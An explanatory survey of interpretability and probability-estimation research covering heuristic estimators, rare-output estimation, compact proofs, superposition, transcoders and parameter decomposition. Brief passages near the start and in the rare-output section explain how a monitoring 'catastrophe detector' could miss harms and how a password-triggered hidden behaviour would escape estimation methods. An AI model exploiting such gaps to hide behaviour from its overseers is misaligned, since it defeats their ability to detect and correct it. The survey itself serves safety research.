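The estimator also needs a precise description of the event whose probability it estimates. One critic in the same discussion objected that whether an action is aligned with someone's intentions depends on the person and the situation, and that nothing inside the model determines which differences matter. ARC provisionally proposes using a second AI system as a "catastrophe detector" and estimating how often it would raise an alarm. The detector's mistakes would then carry over into the estimate. Christiano suggests instead estimating the probability that something would look terribly wrong if people investigated an incident thoroughly, but concedes that a model might do something no investigation would uncover.

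### Trained networks

Training creates structure that random networks lack. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants carry most of the information, but in a trained network a few high-order ones may matter more. ARC plans to give the estimator advice about which ones to track and to update this advice after every training step. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the update rule, which nobody has found yet, is the inductive step.

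ARC has made progress on trained networks by analysing much smaller models by hand. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, describes networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. The goal is to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing it on random lists.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
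| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matched sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into six wedge-shaped regions. In four of them the network is always right. In the other two it compares the numbers using coefficients that are equal to within about 1 part in 2,000, so it chooses wrongly on a sliver of inputs. The sliver covers about 1 input in 13,000, very close to the error rate ARC measured.

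This method does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the network with 432 weights, ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions. It found one that holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, and several others that hold the largest number with one position left out. These values are useful for finding the second-largest number, and ARC used them to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But ARC described only five of the trained network's 16 neurons in this way, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected. The partial description makes it plausible that the network usually succeeds, but it is not enough to distinguish 95% accuracy from 85%.

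Little had changed by the autumn of 2026. Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain "even the simplest networks" to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. Hilton (2026), in the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, still called matching sampling on models with dozens to hundreds of weights a surprisingly difficult target. AIcrowd describes trained networks on its contest page as "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard".

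One person replied to Christiano claiming to have solved the 432-weight network. They reported an accuracy of 0.953019 from the weights and the same figure from sampling, but the code is private. Even with a million random lists, a sampled accuracy would typically be off by about 0.0002, so a match to six decimal places suggests that both figures came from the same lists. If so, the method would have explained the results of a sample but not removed the need for one.

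### Rare outputs of small language models

Researchers have got further with trained language models by running the model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton took transformers with one to four layers and a precisely defined distribution of input texts, and tried to estimate how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular, very unlikely token. Hilton describes the work in a talk, *Low probability estimation* (2025).

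They compared two kinds of method. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change. Suppose the output occurs only when three particular tokens appear in the prompt, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing. The probability of the output is one in a billion. If we draw each of the three tokens half the time instead, the output appears in one run out of eight. We count each of those runs as only (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 billionths, of a run, so the average is again one in a billion. The network's weights help because they show which changes to a prompt make the output more likely.

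The other method, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the activations from which the model calculates its scores. It then fits a probability distribution to these activations and uses the tail to estimate how often the rare token would get the highest score. This method is closer to cumulant propagation, although it starts from samples.

Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. However, it depends on finding inputs that cause the behaviour, and this weakness matters for safety. If a model misbehaves only in response to a password that nobody can guess, the search will probably fail and the estimate will be far too low. Extrapolation doesn't need to find the password, but it assumes that the tail follows the same pattern as the ordinary activations, and a hidden trigger could easily violate that assumption.

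### Compact proofs

A heuristic estimate can be wrong without warning. Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues (2024) looked for proofs instead in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project that ARC supported. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's own research as an attempt to also combine interpretability with formal verification, but using looser arguments instead of proofs.

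Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63 there are 16.8 million possible inputs, so running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This requires no understanding of how the model works, but the work multiplies by 64 with each additional number. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whichever number receives the most. The proof can check how much more attention the larger number in each pair receives, check that the model copies correctly, and put a limit on the effect of everything else. This involves far fewer cases, but the limits allow for more error than actually occurs, so the proof guarantees a lower accuracy than the model has.

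Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof across 151 trained models and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. A more accurate account of the mechanism also gave a guarantee closer to the true accuracy. Understanding can therefore be measured by whether a description of the network leads to a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A trained model contains many small deviations from the neat mechanism, with no pattern that a proof could use. If 100 such deviations each shift a score by 0.01 in a random direction, the total shift is typically about 0.1. A proof that cannot show that they cancel must allow for a shift of 1. These allowances grow from layer to layer until the guarantee is useless. A heuristic estimator can assume that the deviations are independent, which is its main advantage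 over a proof. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), Gabriel Wu tried this on the same kind of task, estimating the average probability that a model gives to the correct maximum.

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024), later applied compact proofs to networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The group consisted of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Two earlier papers had explained how such networks work, but neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. The 2024 paper's more complete explanation gave a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every pair of elements and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks the team trained.

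## Distributed representation and the division of a network into parts

Compact proofs depend on understanding a network's mechanism. People usually come to understand a complicated mechanism by dividing it into parts, then working out what each part does and how the parts combine. This works for a car engine but may not for a trained network.

### What makes a system divisible

In 1962 Herbert Simon described the kind of system that people can study in this way. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building has the same temperature.

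During the first few hours, we can study each room almost in isolation. After that, one thermometer per room is enough, because only a room's overall temperature affects its neighbours. Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable. Interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts, and over long periods the parts affect each other only in aggregate.

Studying parts separately can save an enormous amount of work. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who has to find the whole combination at once needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one by one in about 500 attempts. Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, but he suspected that we might be largely unable to understand complex systems without this structure.

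Bechtel and Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity*, divide the search for parts into decomposition and localisation. Decomposition means working out which smaller tasks make up the system's overall activity, and localisation means finding the components that carry them out. In the exclusive-or network described earlier, decomposition gives the tasks of counting the inputs that are 1 and detecting when both are 1. Localisation assigns the counting to h1 and the detecting to h2.

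A network can be divided into parts even if the parts affect each other a great deal. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, requires only that the parts be independent enough for us to say what each one does. He cites a map of the macaque visual system with 32 brain regions and about 300 connections, roughly a third of all possible ones. Despite these connections, different regions process colour, shape and movement.

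Bechtel also warns against deciding in advance what the tasks must be. James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with a pair of spinning arms that swing outwards as it speeds up, gradually closing the steam valve. A programmer given the same job would probably measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction, but the governor's parts do not correspond to those steps.

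### Local and distributed codes

The most obvious way to represent things in a network is to use one unit for each thing. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things.

For example, a local code for "kitten", "cat", "puppy" and "dog" needs four units. A distributed code needs only two, one that is on for puppies and dogs and another that is on for adults. "Cat" is off-on and "dog" is on-on, so no single unit stands for "cat" or "dog".

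Distributed codes help a network to generalise. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the weights from its "chimpanzee" pattern, it also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions, because the two patterns share many units. In a local code, changing the weights from the chimpanzee unit leaves the weights from the gorilla unit unchanged.

A distributed code is different from a redundant one. If we gave each of the four animals two identical units of its own, we could destroy one unit in each pair without losing information. But if we destroy the age unit in the two-unit code, we can no longer tell cats from kittens or dogs from puppies.

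A distributed code also need not contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. In the animal code, for example, both units have a clear meaning. But if we used the same two-unit code for "copper", "Tuesday", "Beethoven" and "goat", each unit would respond to two unrelated things. A neuron can also be polysemantic without a distributed code, for example if it responded to both copper and Tuesday and no other neuron responded to either.

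A network that uses a distributed code can still have separate parts on a larger scale. Hinton and colleagues expected the brain to have separate modules for very different kinds of information, such as mental images and sentence structure, with a distributed code inside each module.

Sharing units makes it hard to represent several things at once. Hinton and colleagues describe a network with one group of units for a dot's horizontal position and another for its vertical position. Dots at (1, 1) and (2, 2) turn on units 1 and 2 in both groups, but so do dots at (1, 2) and (2, 1). Hinton and colleagues also studied codes in which each unit responds to a wide area that overlaps with other units' areas. These codes can locate a dot very accurately with few units, but only if the dots are far apart.

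### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical account of how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In its model, each feature is a direction in the space of activations. If feature i has strength xᵢ and direction wᵢ, the activations are the sum of all the xᵢwᵢ. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction, then applies a ReLU.

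Suppose a network has two hidden units and has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can use three directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

w_A = (1, 0), w_B = (-0.5, 0.87), w_C = (-0.5, -0.87)

The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is -0.5. The network's reading of A is therefore

ReLU(A - 0.5·B - 0.5·C)

and the formulas for B and C have the same form.

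| Active features | First unit | Second unit | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | -0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | -0.5 | -0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because the ReLU replaces the other two features' readings of -0.5 with zero. When two are active, the reading for each is only 0.5. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the activations are the same as if none were active.

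When A and B are both fully on, the three readings before the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and -1. If each feature is either fully on or fully off, no other combination gives these readings. A researcher with access to the activations could therefore work out that A and B are on, even though the network's own readout gets their strengths wrong.

This arrangement works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If each feature is active half the time, independently of the others, 57% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active 1% of the time, the share falls to 1%.

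The alternative is to give A and B a unit each and always guess the same value for C. When each feature is active half the time, this method has an average squared error of 0.25 per input, compared with 0.56 for the three shared directions. When each feature is active 1% of the time, the shared directions are about 65 times more accurate.

Sharing also makes a component's effect depend on what else is active. Suppose we fix the first hidden unit at zero. When B is the only active feature, B's reading falls from 1 to 0.75. When A and B are both active, B's reading rises from 0.5 to 0.75. An experimenter could conclude that the first unit helps or hinders the network in detecting B, depending on the test inputs.

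### Larger networks and later corrections

Features interfere less in higher dimensions. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/√d, so k active features of strength 1 disturb the reading of another feature by about √(k/d). With 10,000 dimensions and 100 active features, the disturbance is about 0.1, which a network can remove by subtracting a small constant before the ReLU. This holds even if the network represents 100,000 features in total, because inactive features cause no interference. If all 100,000 were active at once, the disturbance would be about 3.2, too large for the network to read a feature of strength 1.

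Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct it. The networks kept only as many features as they had hidden units, unless they had a final ReLU and the features were sparse, in which case they used superposition. For example, five equally important sparse features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon.

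They were unsure how much of this applies to real networks, and suspected that the neat shapes were partly a peculiarity of their toy model. The networks also had unlimited training data, so memorising particular examples gave no advantage. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) extended the work to limited data in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, and found that small networks could store individual training examples in superposition instead of general features.

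Interference can also mislead someone who reads the weights. In the three-feature network, an active B lowers the reading of A by 0.5. A researcher might think the network has learned that B is evidence against A, when the two features only share dimensions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats this as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one example to explaining the model in general. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and most pairs could have a small, meaningless connection of this kind. For any one input, most of these connections do not matter, because most features are inactive. The active features may therefore be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense even when the full set is not.

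### Wrong parts, hidden parts or no parts

People who say that a network cannot be divided into parts may be making any of three claims:

1. Single neurons are the wrong parts.
2. There are good parts, but each is a pattern over many neurons.
3. There are no clean parts at all.

According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic interpretability started from the premise that researchers can understand individual neurons and therefore the connections between them. The evidence against this premise is strong for language models, where, according to Elhage and colleagues, neurons rarely seem to match clean features. Image models have more neurons that do, such as those that detect curves.

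There is also a mathematical reason not to rely on individual units in some layers. Suppose a layer passes on its activations without applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. We can rotate those activations and build the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights. In exact arithmetic the network's output stays the same, but the units hold different values. We therefore cannot determine from the network's behaviour which set of units is the right one.

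Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, give some evidence that good parts exist as directions. If we take the embedding of "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result is close to "queen", as if separate directions stood for gender and royalty. The toy networks give clearer evidence, but Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves and so knew what to look for. Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, and Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a satisfactory definition of "feature". Researchers now search large models for these directions with sparse autoencoders and other methods.

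Some features need more than one direction to represent them. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. A circle has two dimensions, and one alone can't identify every day. If Monday is at the top, Tuesday and Sunday are at the same height, so height doesn't distinguish them.

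Networks can share neurons when they calculate as well as when they store information. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks could calculate absolute values in superposition. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues (2024) then proved that one layer with about m^(2/3) neurons can check whether both features are active in every pair among m features. The proof allows small errors and assumes that few features are active at once. For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, but m^(2/3) is only 100. The number of neurons required is higher than this because the proof also involves constants and logarithms.

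Roughly, each neuron in the construction adds up a random selection of features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it turns on when at least two of its features are active. To check a pair of features, the network averages the outputs of the neurons whose selections include both. The layer's work is easy to decompose into 499,500 simple tasks, but these tasks share neurons, so they can't be localised to separate ones.

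It is harder to show that a network has no clean parts. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that some explanations in neuroscience use neither decomposition nor localisation. *Getting over Atomism* takes a middle position, in which a system has parts but what each part does depends on its context. The three-feature network fits this description if we treat its hidden units as the parts.

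Bechtel objects to a similar argument because its proponents assume that every part of a system interacts with every other part. He cites a 1991 experiment in which Jacobs, Jordan and Barto combined three small networks, and training determined which one would respond to each input. The system learned to use one network to identify a letter and another to locate it, although nobody had assigned those tasks. This is weak evidence that an ordinary large network would develop specialised parts, because the designers had already divided the system into three.

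If researchers fail to find parts, their methods may be inadequate. They can test these methods on a system whose parts are already known.

### The microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran such a test on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. The chip has registers that hold numbers, an arithmetic unit built from adders, and a decoder that turns each instruction into electrical signals.

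Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections of all 3,510 transistors. With a simulation built from this map, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and change any of them. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and applied standard methods from neuroscience while each game started up.

| Analysis | Result | Comparison with the known design |
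|---|---|---|
| Jamming each transistor on, one at a time | 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one | The transistors do simple jobs such as addition, which are not specific to any game |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with screen brightness | A few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel | The five transistors in the published examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
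| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms similar to those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products and say little about how information flows |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | The registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall there was no influence in the other direction | The influence runs both ways |
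| Summarising all activity with six patterns | Some patterns matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | The signals are real, but they do not explain how the chip carries out instructions |

Each method found some real structure, but even combined, they did not reveal the chip's organisation as engineering students learn it. Jonas and Kording blame the methods and do not think the chip is beyond neuroscientists' understanding. They suggest running simpler code that isolates one operation, using analyses that look for a hierarchy, and starting with better theories. For example, someone who knew that microprocessors contain adders could have searched for one.

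Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, examined the practice of damaging one component at a time. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Silencing one neuron along with all 11 of its connections had almost no effect, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. This is possible because a neuron with a missing connection can send the wrong signals, while a silenced neuron sends none.

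They then damaged many combinations of components and calculated each component's Shapley value, which is the average difference it makes when we add the components back in a random order. Suppose a system works if either of two parts works. Removing one part has no effect, so testing one part at a time would make both seem unimportant. Each part has a Shapley value of one half, because the first part we add makes the system work, and each part comes first in half of the orders. The neuron that had seemed unimportant was the most influential in the network by this measure.

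This is a better way to measure importance, but a ranking of the chip's 3,510 transistors would still not show that some of them form an adder. The number of combinations also doubles with each added component, so only a sample of them can be tested in a large system.

In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) disturbed transistors on the same chip to find out which ones affected which others, then trained a transformer to recognise these relationships from ordinary recordings of one half of the chip. On the other half, the transformer clearly outperformed Granger causality and other standard methods. However, it needed many known relationships from the same chip, and it finds connections between pairs of transistors, which is far from identifying a register or an adder.

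*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that Jonas and Kording lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, and that researchers who study AI models are making the same mistake. The comparison is only partly fair, because Jonas and Kording only watched three games start up, while someone studying a neural network can design inputs to isolate one task.

The study mainly shows that we should be cautious about negative results. The methods missed the chip's organisation even though the chip has very clear parts and the data were complete, and the same could happen with a neural network. But the study gives no reason to expect networks to have such clear parts. Engineers designed the chip in modules, whereas training adjusts a network's weights only to improve its outputs.

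### Replay without parts

These difficulties don't prevent a replay, because the weights already include the interference between features. If A and B are active in the three-feature network, the arithmetic gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, whether or not the person doing it knows that three features share two units.

The same is true of the microprocessor. Jonas and Kording describe the simulation as perfect, and someone who doesn't know what a register is can use it to start Donkey Kong. But their simulator ran only about 1,000 clock cycles per second, while the original chip in an Atari console ran more than a million.

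## How much behaviour the recovered parts reproduce

Researchers who think they have found a network's parts can build a replacement from those parts alone and compare its behaviour with the original's. For the microprocessor, this would mean building a chip from the proposed adders and registers and checking whether it starts Donkey Kong. In a neural network, researchers can also replace a single layer and leave the rest unchanged. The parts account for all of the original's behaviour except what the replacement fails to reproduce, which depended on something they leave out.

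### Measuring what survives

One measure compares the numbers inside the network. Let y be a layer's true output for a token, ŷ the output that the parts produce instead, and ȳ the layer's average output over many tokens. The reconstruction error is

(average of |y - ŷ|²) / (average of |y - ȳ|²)

The reconstruction error is 0 if the parts reproduce the layer perfectly and 1 if they do no better than always giving the average. Suppose one unit outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four tokens, which has a variance of 5. A replacement that outputs 2, 5, 6 and 7 has an average squared error of 0.5, so its reconstruction error is 0.5 / 5, or 10%.

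Other measures compare the final outputs. The simplest is how often both networks give the highest score to the same token. Another is KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. In the earlier four-word example, the KL divergence between the large model and the draft model is 0.07.

A replacement method that works well on one layer may work badly when applied to the whole network. If each of 40 layers independently kept 99% of performance, only 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, would remain. At 95% per layer, 13% would remain. Real errors are not independent. Later layers may correct some of them, but errors can also grow, because replaced layers receive input from other replaced layers, which differs from the input they were fitted to. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports this pattern in an image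 classifier. Performance stayed close to normal when the researchers replaced parts of the last few layers, but fell when they did the same in every layer for the whole image.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The best-known tool for finding parts in large models is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. It works in three steps:

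1. An encoder gives every feature a score, which is the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction.
2. The program keeps only the highest scores, or those above a threshold, and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining score by the feature's output direction and adds the results.

Training adjusts the directions until the sum is close to the original activations. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

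An autoencoder that uses the three directions of the three-feature network from the previous section reproduces the activations correctly when only A is on. The activations are (1, 0) and the scores are 1, -0.5 and -0.5. The autoencoder keeps only the positive score, which is A's, and returns (1, 0). When A and B are both on, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the two positive scores are 0.5 each, so it returns (0.25, 0.43), half the correct values.

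An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder approximates part of that computation. Each transformer layer has an attention step and an MLP block, a small plain network that processes each token separately. The transcoder predicts the block's output from its input, again using only a few features, so it can stand in for the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature detected at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

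Early results were poor. In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The resulting model performed only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its pretraining, according to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). More recent work has mostly used transcoders. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on two of Anthropic's models (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025), and Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained one on an open model from Alibaba (*Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026).

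| Model | Features | Active features per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all 17 MLP blocks of the 18-layer model at once. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which is the result expected if each replaced block independently preserved 96% of matches. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or gave its prediction a probability above 80%. However, the replacement still used the original's attention steps, so the features performed only part of the computation.

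When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of the Qwen model the same number of active features, the error was over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. Letting training move features to the harder layers lowered the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

The measured error was proportional to the number of transcoder features to the power of -0.16, so doubling the number of features removes about 11% of the error. If that trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. This estimate is rough because the measurements covered only a fourfold range of sizes, but it suggests that larger transcoders alone will not make the error negligible soon.

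A replacement with lower reconstruction error doesn't always behave more like the original model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built replacements from the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones for each token and training a linear correction for the output. These replacements had higher reconstruction error than transcoders, but their token probabilities were closer to the original model's. Part of what a transcoder captures therefore seems to have little effect on the output.

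Many transcoder features were nearly copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most models tested, such features accounted for around half or more of all feature activity. This weakens the claim that single neurons are the wrong parts to study, at least for a neuron's strongest activations. At weaker activations, neurons respond to more unrelated things than transcoder features do. Transcoders also represented particular two-word phrases much better than neurons did. For 75.6% of the phrases tested, they had a feature that was most active on that phrase, whereas almost no phrase had such a neuron.

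All these tests use the features as exact numbers, without their labels. Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active and how strongly. Someone with only the labels would therefore reproduce less of the behaviour than the figures above suggest.

### Error terms in circuit tracing

To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement so that it matches the original model exactly on that prompt. They run the original on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP block's true output and the transcoder's output, and add this difference back as a fixed number called an error term. If the true output is 10 and the transcoder gives 8.5, the error term is 1.5. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values from the original run.

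With these values fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions. A feature with strength 2 and a connection of weight 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the next feature. Researchers can draw these contributions as a graph from the prompt to the output, and then remove the least important features and other nodes. After nine tenths of all nodes are removed, the graph typically explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour.

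In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and those features activate a feature that promotes the output "DAG".

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the match with the original is exact only because the error terms supply everything the transcoder missed. For a new prompt, the error terms can be found only by running the original model, so the corrected replacement can help explain an output the model has already produced but cannot predict one in advance.

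Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or the prompt instead of error terms, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. It is usually lower, because an error term can enter at any step. If every node gets 90% of its input from features or the prompt, the completeness score is 0.9, but a chain of four steps has a replacement score of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

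Zhuo and colleagues report average scores of 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement on the Qwen model. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source program for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.95 for completeness and about 0.8 for replacement on two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

A graph can have high scores and still describe the wrong mechanism. Suppose that in the original network, feature A activates B, and B activates C. A cross-layer transcoder can represent this as A contributing directly to both B and C. The outputs are the same on ordinary inputs, but if we turn B off, C turns off in the original and stays on in the replacement. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that this happens in a small network whose true circuit is known, and that the usual training penalty for using many features can encourage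 it. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example from a real model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer has a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version has Copenhagen features only in the first layer.

Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and to the corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs were still useful for ranking effects, since their estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features.

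Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out any computation that determines them. When Claude was asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)", but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was right.

### Dividing the weights

Transcoders approximate a network's calculations with a different kind of calculation, whereas parameter decomposition divides the network's own weights into components that add up to the original weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two earlier versions of parameter decomposition. Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits the full set of weights into components and trains them so that each input needs only a few. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and others introduced in 2025,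 saves computation by using simpler components and a trained function that estimates which ones matter for each input.

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied an improved version to a complete small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix. It calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and multiplies a fixed pattern by that sum. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) calculates x1 + 2·x2 and multiplies the result by the pattern (2, 1). A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share the same neurons.

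A piece counts as unnecessary for an input only if the program can remove it in any combination with other unnecessary pieces without changing the output much. This test is stricter than removing them all at once. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score by 3, so both are necessary. During training, the program searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most and adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

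The final decomposition had about 10,000 active pieces, and an average token needed 205 of them. Many had a recognisable role. For example, two pieces in one attention step work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when it uses only some of the pieces. The loss is the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The last column gives the point in training when the original model had the same loss.

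| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column makes the results look worse than the loss does. Between the original and the fourth row, the typical probability of the correct token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. The equivalent share of training falls much further, because late training brings only small improvements. Even the complete set of pieces doesn't quite match the original, because the pieces don't add up exactly to the original's weights and this test leaves out the small difference.

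The pieces reproduced the original model's output much less accurately when the program searched harder for damaging removals. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the output bore almost no relation to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search may not be desirable, but the decomposition therefore cannot guarantee the model's behaviour under every permitted removal.

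It is hard to say whether this method is better than transcoders. Unlike transcoders, it divides the attention weights as well as the MLP weights. With each method's usual training, it also reproduced the small model's MLP blocks more accurately for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both for the same goals, although their method still did better when the test differed from the training. Nobody has published comparable figures for a large model.

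### Networks trained with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to divide into parts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes language models that OpenAI trained on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

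The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. Removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the network made performance on the task much worse.

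The complete circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. At the end of the string, a later attention step uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output from it. The model uses this copied value to choose the closing mark.

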